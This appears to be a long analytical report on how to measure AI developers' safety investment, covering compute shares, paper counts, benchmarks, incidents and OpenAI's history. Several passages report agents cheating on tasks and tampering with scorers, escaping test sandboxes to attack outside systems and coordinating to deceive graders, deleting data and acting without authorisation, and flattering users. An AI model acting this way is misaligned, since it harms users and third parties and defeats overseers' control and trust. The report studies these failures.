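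In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

The company calls this a conservative estimate. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic did not count work that improves both safety and capability, or the computing power for its safety classifiers, which check for dangerous requests and answers. The company also warns that the share does not measure its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model.

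News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to IT之家, safety took about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead gives 12% as AI-driven research's share of all research computing power, which would not measure safety's share. Both reports give the same 6% figure.

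Safety's share of computing power in a single week can also be misleading. If safety research normally uses 6 out of 100 units, and the company starts a training run that needs another 100, safety's share falls to 3% even though nobody has cut anything. A company could also make the share look higher than usual by choosing which week to report.

That 6% may be a large amount of money. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The 6% applies only to the research part of that spending. If the July week was typical and research took half of the total, safety research used about $300 million of computing power in those three months. The figure would be $150 million if research took a quarter of the total, and $450 million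 if it took three-quarters.

The lowest of these estimates is fifteen times the total cost IBM reported for building its flagship model, so IBM would have spent far less even if that whole budget had gone to safety. Comparing safety's share of each budget also has a problem, because Anthropic's computing budget is growing about fourfold a year. If safety's share halved over a year of such growth, the amount spent on it would still double.

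Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises its AI agents, which show effort that the 6% does not capture. In August, a monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in all. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people examine the 50 or so most serious. Whether 50 is enough depends on how well the software ranks the flagged transcripts, which a budget share cannot measure.

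### Research papers

Publications are the easiest measure for outsiders to collect. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* measures safety's share of the research that three AI companies publish and finds a "very robust downwards trend" at Anthropic. It concludes that Anthropic's reputation for safety comes mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by current publications might rank it equal to a competitor.

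Safety's share of published articles may have fallen simply because the teams that build products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, started to publish more, a possibility discussed in the analysis. If a company published 20 safety articles out of 25 one year and 30 out of 60 the next, safety's share would drop from 80% to 50% even though the number of safety articles rose by half.

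Another version of the analysis, *safety blogs*, says its biggest fault is that it counts every publication equally, although publications mean quite different things at the three companies. A short note about a software bug counts as much as a year-long study. *Safety blogs* suggests counting preprints, which are papers posted before formal review. This would also include companies that keep no tidy list of their research.

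*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss and colleagues, 2025) compares safety and reliability research at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It draws on 1,178 safety and reliability papers, identified among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before release, namely alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues also found little research on several risky uses and effects of released systems, including health care, finance, false statements by models and addictive features.

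This seems to support the idea that aiming at AGI changes the kind of safety work a company does. Yet all five companies also had products on the market, and having customers had evidently not led them to publish much about how those products fail. One possible reason is that such research relies on private records of what users did, and a paper showing that a company's chatbot misleads patients would help anyone suing the company. The companies may do more of this work than they publish, in which case paper counts understate reliability work in particular. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to data on systems in use, which would help settle the question.

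The result also depends on what counts as a safety paper. An earlier count by Oscar Delaney and colleagues, covering Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from 2022 to mid-2024, included only research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. The count by Strauss and colleagues could include a paper on reducing errors in a medical assistant that Delaney's would exclude.

### Work that is both safety and product development

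The hardest problem in measuring safety investment, whether by staff, money, computing power or papers, is that the same work can serve product development, reliability and alignment. A newly trained language model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. To change this, developers typically have people write good answers or choose the better of two, then train the model to produce answers of the preferred kind. This training makes the model a better product because it is more likely to follow instructions. It also improves reliability, because the model makes fewer mistakes on ordinary tasks, and alignment, because the model is more likely to pursue what its developers intend and to refuse a request for help with a weapon. The company pays for this training once, and an accountant could reasonably record the expense under product development, reliability or alignment.

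Work outside training can also prevent harm while promoting a company's products. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how security teams used the company's model, Claude, to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them.

An invented example shows how much the definition matters. Two developers each spend $100 million a year on research and development:

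| Work | AGI laboratory | Product company |
|---|---|---|
| Research on catastrophic risks | $6 million | $1 million |
| Filters that block misuse | $4 million | $3 million |
| Tests of whether the system does its job | $5 million | $15 million |
| Training the model to follow instructions | $10 million | $20 million |
| Everything else | $75 million | $61 million |

Each definition below adds one more kind of work to the definition above it:

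| What counts as safety | AGI laboratory | Product company |
|---|---|---|
| Only research on catastrophic risks | 6% | 1% |
| Also filters | 10% | 4% |
| Also tests of whether the system does its job | 15% | 19% |
| Also training to follow instructions | 25% | 39% |

The laboratory's share quadruples and the product company's rises from 1% to 39%, though neither spends more. The laboratory appears six times as careful as the product company under the first definition but clearly less careful under the last.

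Splitting the disputed item in half would put the laboratory at 20% and the product company at 29%, but the choice of half is arbitrary. A better method in principle is to estimate what the company would have spent anyway. If the product company would have spent $18 million on training its model to follow instructions just to satisfy customers, only the other $2 million is extra effort for safety. But only its managers could make that estimate, and they would have an obvious interest in the result.

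Anthropic's 6% is based on a strict definition that excludes work that also improves capability. Two recent proposals are equally strict. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly and would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss capability research.

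Westover and Sheffield want to slow AI progress by limiting the computing power that companies devote to it, so a strict rule about what counts as safety research makes sense. A loose one would let a company relabel its next training run as safety research. But the same rule is a poor measure of safety effort, especially for product companies. Customers pay for safety that also makes a product work better, so a company that responds to its customers will mostly do work that the rule excludes. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computing power as negligible. That does no harm in a plan to slow AI down, but a measure of safety effort that did the same would leave out much of the safety research that people do by thinking and reading.

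### What a fair comparison would need

To compare the two orientations, researchers would need at least a year of figures from companies such as Cohere and IBM and from AGI laboratories of similar size. The figures would have to separate catastrophic-risk work, reliability work and work that serves both purposes, so that readers could apply whichever definition of safety they prefer.

Dean and Larsen's plan includes much of the necessary bookkeeping. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, and AI and human reviewers would classify the jobs. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that are not capability research. An independent auditor would check the results. In Dean and Larsen's made-up example of a disclosure, safeguard classifiers and non-capability research each take 4% of all computing power.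 If a company with those figures left out the classifiers, as Anthropic did, it would omit as much computing power as all its non-capability research uses.

Companies would still be tempted to put work in the wrong category, one of the abuses Dean and Larsen worry about most. They think tougher audits could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, the error could be as large as the entire share Anthropic reported for safety.

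Anthropic calls its own measures a prototype and accepts that comparing laboratories would require a common method and independent checks. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data for that purpose. An audit of product companies, though, should start with payroll rather than chips. If a company's safety effort consists mainly of employees who read customer complaints and check an assistant's answers against the refund rules, most of its cost will be salaries.

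## Failures and test results of released AI systems

The behaviour of released systems is better evidence of reliability than a company's promises or budget. If customers make developers careful, models from deployment-oriented companies should do at least as well as AGI laboratories' models on the same tests. Few tests include models from both kinds of developer, but those published in 2026 still show how much results vary between companies with the same aim and between models from the same company.

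### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each of 20 models works through 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Tampering with the program that scores the work also counts as cheating.

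Gray Swan lists this test under loss of control, one of its catastrophic risks, but the team that lost its file would call the agent unreliable. The results are therefore relevant to both kinds of safety.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
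| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models (free for anyone to download) | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Both are AGI companies, as are xAI and Google DeepMind, which made the two worst models. Of the developers compared, Nvidia comes closest to being outside the AGI group, and its open-weight model was among the worst, along with models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot.

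Google's best and worst models are 54.8 points apart, which is 88% of the gap between the best and worst of all models tested. Both come from the same company, so its mission and culture cannot explain all of the difference. A model's size, age and training probably matter a great deal. Anthropic's Opus line also went from 14.1% in version 5 to 4.1% in version 5.5, with no known change in the company's mission.

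Small differences between scores in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end is just below Gemini 4 Neon's score. The ranking also depends on the hazard tested. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it a reason not to offend them.

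The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of AI models' hacking ability. It defined cheating as any action that went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule, and used an AI monitor to check each run. The monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates between 11.4% and 14.1% for three OpenAI models, and of 7.8% and 9.1% for two Anthropic models. Anthropic's models did better than OpenAI's in these tests but worse in Gray Swan's, although AISI and Gray Swan tested different versions.

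Whether an AI agent cheats may depend more on the agents around it than on which company developed it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer could therefore publish an excellent score for an agent tested alone, even if that agent would cheat often when customers ran it in a team.

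### Tests that include a business supplier

Most of the comparisons that would settle the matter leave out Cohere, IBM and Amazon. The five models UK AISI tested all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Rabanser and colleagues' study of agent reliability covered only those two developers and Google. The test results the Future of Life Institute collected for its 2026 index include the French developer Mistral. Mistral's aim is unclear, but it is the closest to a business supplier of the eight developers with results.

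| Developer | Refusing harmful requests (out of 1) | Mixed safety tests (out of 1) | Truthfulness (out of 1) | Error in stated confidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 28.1 |
| OpenAI | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 41.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 50.3 |
| xAI | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 57.1 |
| Z.ai | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 58.5 |
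| Alibaba | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 66.3 |
| Mistral | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 80.5 |

Mistral comes last in three columns and second in the fourth. The first column uses AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse. A low score there is a weakness against misuse, but it doesn't show that the model makes mistakes in ordinary office work. A company whose customers build their own services might also leave some of the filtering to those customers.

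The second column, from a collection of tests called HELM Safety, is weaker evidence against these companies than it appears. One of its five parts is a multiple-choice test of social bias, on which Mistral scored 0.14 and Google DeepMind scored zero. Guessing among the three answers would score about 0.33, so the models may have answered in a format the scoring program could not read. Google DeepMind's average of 0.87 is its average without that zero, and would be 0.70 with it. If the bias test is left out for every company, Mistral rises to about 0.8 and Z.ai comes last.

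The last column is the closest to a measure of product reliability. It compares each model's stated confidence with its accuracy on 2,500 difficult academic questions. A model that gave 90% confidence for every answer but got only 10% right would have an error of 80, about the same as Mistral's. Users of such a model cannot tell which answers to check. Mistral's model appears from its name to date from December 2025, so it may have been older than some of its competitors, and few businesses need answers to questions this hard. Even so, Mistral, the developer closest to being a business supplier, did worst on the measure its customers have most reason to care about.

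Another difficulty with factual tests is that a model can avoid mistakes by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong guesses but not admissions of ignorance. In results from Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and had a net score of 43. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the model got about 24% wrong and declined about 9%, so when it did not know the answer, it guessed wrongly nearly three times out of four. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, guessed wrongly in only 1% of such cases.

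A bank might reasonably prefer the model that declines to answer, as long as someone else can answer the customer's question, while a researcher with an obscure question would prefer the one that knows more. So product companies that build small models for narrow jobs could look very reliable on one measure and very poor on the other.

Vectara, which sells AI software to businesses, runs a test closer to office work. It measures how often models summarising a document add claims that the document does not support. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) gives May error rates of 10.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, the more powerful of the two Claude models.

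Rabanser and colleagues also found that, in agents, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. This may be because larger models can attempt a task in more ways and do not always use the same one. If IBM's small models were more consistent than OpenAI's, the reason could therefore be their size rather than IBM's goals in developing them. The researchers also found that the most common violation in customer-service tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount, a mistake any business customer would notice.

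### Failures in consumer products

Some of the best-known failures happened because companies wanted to win or please customers. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine while trying to take users from Google. In long conversations, the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users and told a journalist it loved him. Microsoft said very long conversations could confuse the model, and it limited their length. A year later, Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google said it had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

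A desire for AGI explains little about either case. Both companies were adding features to products that they already sold or wanted to sell, and customers found the faults within days. Google's mistake also shows that a safety measure can make a product less reliable, since the tuning was meant to prevent biased pictures.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a clearer case because the company explained what went wrong. The updated model flattered users and agreed with bad ideas. In May, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new signal favoured flattery and weakened another signal that had limited it. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, its other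 tests looked good and trial users liked the new version, so it released the update. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and told the Future of Life Institute that this had been a successful use of its ability to roll back a model worldwide.

In this case, OpenAI trained a fault into its model by following feedback from customers who rewarded it, whereas the usual claim about products assumes that customers reward reliability. OpenAI is an AGI laboratory, but it made this mistake by measuring success as a product company does.

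*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, suggests a cause of flattery and cheating on tests that doesn't depend on whether a company is pursuing AGI or deployment. Developers train models on substitutes for what they want, such as user ratings in place of helpfulness and passed tests in place of working code. Both behaviors would then be forms of reward hacking, and a company could get either one by relying too heavily on a convenient score.

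Lawsuits over deaths make more serious allegations. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide have sued OpenAI. They say internal policy documents show that the company deliberately removed safeguards in the months before his death. Another couple allege that ChatGPT falsely reassured their 19-year-old son about a drug combination that killed him. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has since replaced the version he used. Google faces a similar suit over its Gemini chatbot, and says that Gemini repeatedly referred the user to a crisis line. These are one side's claims, and courts may reject them.

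In 2026, Character.AI, which offers conversations with fictional characters, settled a suit over the death of a 14-year-old, along with four other cases. Google, also a defendant, said that Character.AI was a separate company that ran its own models. A settlement does not establish fault. Character.AI's product had a much narrower purpose than ChatGPT but still faced similar lawsuits. If the allegations are right, part of the problem was users' dependence on the product, a risk that comes from pursuing engagement rather than AGI.

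Court filings in New Mexico come closest to showing a manager's motive. The state alleged that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic conversations despite repeated warnings from the company's integrity staff. Meta said the state had read the documents selectively. A jury later ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, but Meta had asked the judge to keep AI chatbots out of the trial, so the verdict is poor evidence about them. If the allegation is true, Zuckerberg overrode the company's safety staff on an ordinary consumer feature unrelated to AGI.

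Neither the aim of building AGI nor the aim of deploying products explains the failure of xAI's image generator very well. Researchers found that Grok had created about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks in early 2026, including around 23,000 that depicted children. xAI first blamed users, then announced restrictions eleven days later, but people could still get around them by using the separate Grok app. Preventing such images requires content filters and managers willing to install them before release, not a solution to superintelligence alignment. xAI also shares its aim of building AGI with companies that have better records.

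### Agents that entered outside systems

The 2026 incidents in which agents broke into other organisations' computers are harder to blame on customers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a summary of the company's incident report, says that OpenAI reduced two models' usual refusals of hacking requests for the test. Agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them.

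*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and UK AISI disclosed further incidents on a single day in August. In one, an agent faked identities to plant malicious software, and in another, an agent broke into a real website. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes unauthorised online actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Anthropic also disclosed four break-ins during its own tests. It said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It also said the models gave too little weight to signs that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

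During training, rather than in a hacking test, an experimental Alibaba agent called ROME probed the company's internal networks, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mining cryptocurrency. It had no instructions to do any of this. The Future of Life Institute notes that Alibaba's firewall, not the research team, detected the activity.

The aim of building AGI explains part of this record. A company that wants the most capable model possible will produce agents that can break into computers, and one that fears catastrophe will test them for that ability. A firm selling invoice-sorting software would have had no reason to run OpenAI's test. Greater effort on catastrophic risk therefore led to some of the tests in which these failures occurred. That does not excuse how the laboratories ran them, because anyone who reduces a hacking agent's refusals needs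 to be certain that it can't reach the internet. These were ordinary engineering mistakes, of the kind a bank's security department exists to prevent. OpenAI paused some of its training in the following months.

Agents have also overstepped their instructions in everyday products. Rabanser and colleagues begin with three examples. An assistant from Replit, which sells programming tools, deleted a customer's working database despite orders not to. OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The three organisations had very different purposes, but each deployed a system that had seemed capable enough and then failed in use.

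### Why incident counts mislead

Comparing companies by their number of failures can be misleading. In the Future of Life Institute's list of serious incidents, OpenAI has several entries involving deaths, while Mistral's only entry is for an incident in which criminals stole its source code. By this list alone, Mistral would be the safest of the nine companies, but its model refused fewer harmful requests than the model of any other company with test results.

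Popularity accounts for some of the difference in reported incidents. Suppose one chatbot has 500 million users and 100 reported incidents, while another has 2 million users and 2 incidents. The first has fifty times as many incidents, but only a fifth as many per user. Time spent matters too, since someone who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours a day has more chances to be harmed than someone who asks for a recipe once a week. Companies rarely publish the figures needed to correct for either.

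Disclosure also varies. One of Anthropic's two entries is a spying campaign that the company found and reported itself. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about thirty targets. DeepSeek's exposed database is listed only because outside security researchers came across it. More than a million records, including users' conversations, were open to anyone. DeepSeek secured the database soon after the researchers contacted the company, but never replied to them.

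A careful company can therefore look worse than a careless one. Suppose one developer has 50 incidents, detects 80% of them and publishes all 40 that it detects, while another has 200, detects 20% and publishes only a quarter of those, or ten. The first would appear to have four times as many incidents as the second, though it had a quarter as many. Anthropic and OpenAI have given unusually detailed accounts of their agents' break-ins, which a developer that kept no records of its agents' actions could not have done.

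Collections of users' complaints don't rely on companies, but they have other biases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents and describes them as "Reports, not verified events". Its published reports come from the code-sharing site GitHub and the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong. Programmers post on these sites far more than bank tellers do, so reports about coding agents are likely to dominate, and a fault in an insurer's claims system might never appear. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of the reports as involving no real damage and 3.4% as severe. Counting all the reports equally would make a model that irritates many programmers look more dangerous than one that destroys a few companies' data.

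A fair comparison would need the number of tasks each system carried out, the share that somebody checked, and the harm each failure caused. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that nobody has even the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy or explainability. Business suppliers such as IBM and Cohere are especially hard to judge from public records because their customers often run the models inside private systems. A bank whose assistant misreads account balances, for example, will usually report the problem to the supplier rather than the press.

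## Histories of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

A company's history can help test whether its aim affects its safety effort, because many of its people, habits and legal duties stay the same while something else changes. If OpenAI kept its aim of building AGI but put less effort into safety after it began selling products, the aim alone cannot explain the drop. Likewise, a shared aim alone cannot explain why Anthropic and xAI treat safety very differently.

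Histories can establish the order of events and the reasons people gave for their decisions, but not what would have happened otherwise. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have spent longer on safety research, or it might have run out of money for it. Several things also tend to change at once, so a fall in safety effort after a product launch could be due to a new rival or new managers instead.

### OpenAI from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

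In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released the smallest of four versions first and the other three over the next nine months, while outside researchers looked for misuse. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

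OpenAI had nothing to sell in early 2019, so the delay lost it no customers, and no rival was about to overtake it with a popular chatbot. The delay is therefore weak evidence that an AGI laboratory takes more care than a product company would.

In the same year, according to *Timeline of OpenAI*, the company created a for-profit arm because training the best models was becoming so expensive. The arm capped investors' returns and remained under the control of the original non-profit. Microsoft then provided money and cloud computing. In 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, its next model, through an interface that let other companies' software use the model while it stayed on OpenAI's computers.

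The *Timeline* links this tighter control to growing concern about misuse. A developer can cut off an abusive customer who uses a model on the developer's computers, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. OpenAI's first commercial product was therefore also a safety measure, which counts against the idea that commerce made the company careless from the start.

After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, OpenAI had far more customers and rivals. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days to examine new models. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. OpenAI pursued AGI throughout this period, so if the quicker tests were also worse, the cause was probably something that had changed, such as the number of rivals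 or the pace of releases.

### The 20% promise to Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

That promise was smaller than it sounds because it covered only computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, Superalignment would get 20 units over four years. If the company used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use every year, it would use 4,000 units over the four years, and the team's 20 would be 0.5% of the total.

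Even so, OpenAI apparently fell well short. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team's computing power had never come close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Fortune cited about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. OpenAI did not publish a figure, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

By then OpenAI had also tested the structure meant to put its mission ahead of profit. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, because it did not trust him to be candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to put the mission first but could not use it when the staff and Microsoft opposed it. Loyalty to Altman is a plausible reason for the revolt, and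 so is concern for their own money, since many employees owned a stake in the company.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved Superalignment's remaining work into other research groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

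Leike thought that products, rather than a focus on AGI, were crowding out safety at OpenAI, and that a stronger belief in AGI would help restore attention to safety. He ended his message by urging employees to "feel the AGI" and to act with the seriousness their work deserved. Anthropic's founders had said something similar when they left OpenAI.

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) wrote that OpenAI and its competitors were racing to make systems as capable and autonomous as possible. He also thought OpenAI had probably abandoned public safety for profit and was starting to behave like a normal company. He rejected the explanation that Superalignment had become unnecessary, because its leaders could have moved to equally well-paid work on making AI more capable instead of leaving. In his view, people with their skills would leave the leading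 laboratory only if they had given up on its commitment to safety.

This argument fits Leike better than Sutskever, who wrote when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. Sutskever had also voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, which gave him enough reason to leave.

The two explanations are hard to separate because OpenAI could use the same chips to train its next model, which brings it closer to AGI, to answer ChatGPT users' questions, which brings in money, or to run Superalignment's experiments. Unless OpenAI publishes how it divided its computing power in 2023 and 2024, nobody outside the company can tell whether training or ChatGPT got what the safety team had asked for.

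### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) describes how the company's approach had changed. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI would suddenly go from solving toy problems to changing the world. A developer who believes this can learn little from releasing weak systems, and can only practice for that moment by treating them as if they were dangerous. OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 this way.

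OpenAI now regarded AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system is only somewhat more powerful than the last, developers can learn how to make the next one safe by watching how people use and misuse the current one. The company concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

It was trying to build AGI under both views, but its belief about how AGI would arrive changed, and that alone made it see withholding a model as a missed chance to learn rather than a precaution. Two laboratories with the same aim could therefore adopt opposite release policies, each in the name of safety.

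The Decoder noted that the new view suited OpenAI's commercial strategy. OpenAI had been selling access to its models for nearly five years when it published this account. That timing is equally consistent with a commercial motive and an honest change of mind, since companies learn from the products they sell.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed the history. He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually, which was fully consistent with its current policy, and that the caution had been reasonable given what people knew in 2019. He also worried that OpenAI was now asking people with concerns to prove that danger was imminent before it would slow down. OpenAI appears to have softened the passage later. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes an earlier version that called the old level of caution "disproportionate", which the current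 text has changed to "outsized".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence depends on unproven assumptions, which the company should take responsibility for proving. It adds that OpenAI left out alignment difficulties it had previously acknowledged. OpenAI had sounded more worried two years earlier in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where it promised to act as if the risks were existential and to change its plans for continuous deployment significantly if the balance between benefits and harms shifted.

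Learning from release works when failures are visible and small enough to recover from, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. It is much less suited to a model that causes harm before release, as happened in 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed parts of its work at least five times between July and October 2026. The table draws on two OpenAI posts, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and two news reports, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

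| What OpenAI stopped | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a model made for very long tasks | Reported on 20 July | The model failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered |
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use online tools | After the July break-in | Agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on new models meant for release | Two weeks, reported on 18 August | The break-in, and signs that a coming model, Astra, was a dangerously good hacker |
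| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had escaped from a restricted environment |
| A planned launch of an Astra model | Around 1 October | The model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests |

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the August pause, and reported that the new security work had caused great expense and delay. It estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being checked. This figure is separate from the 20% it promised Superalignment. If the monitored activity used a tenth of the company's computing power, monitoring would use about another 2%.

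Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) links to its report that OpenAI was paying more than $500,000 a day to review old records for unauthorised activity by its agents. Three months at that rate would cost about $46 million. This could fairly count as safety investment, although better monitoring might have made some of it unnecessary. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

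The pauses delayed Astra only briefly. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had launched it with extra safeguards by 11 September, less than four weeks after announcing the August pause. By comparison, the company took nine months to release all of GPT-2.

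OpenAI's aim didn't change between the spring and autumn of 2026, so something else must have caused the increase in safety effort. The break-ins are the obvious cause, but the company was also under pressure from its staff. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had led safety or mission work.

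OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons both to look responsible and to keep their products competitive. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, adds that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If the chips used for training can also serve customers, pausing training was a smaller sacrifice than usual.

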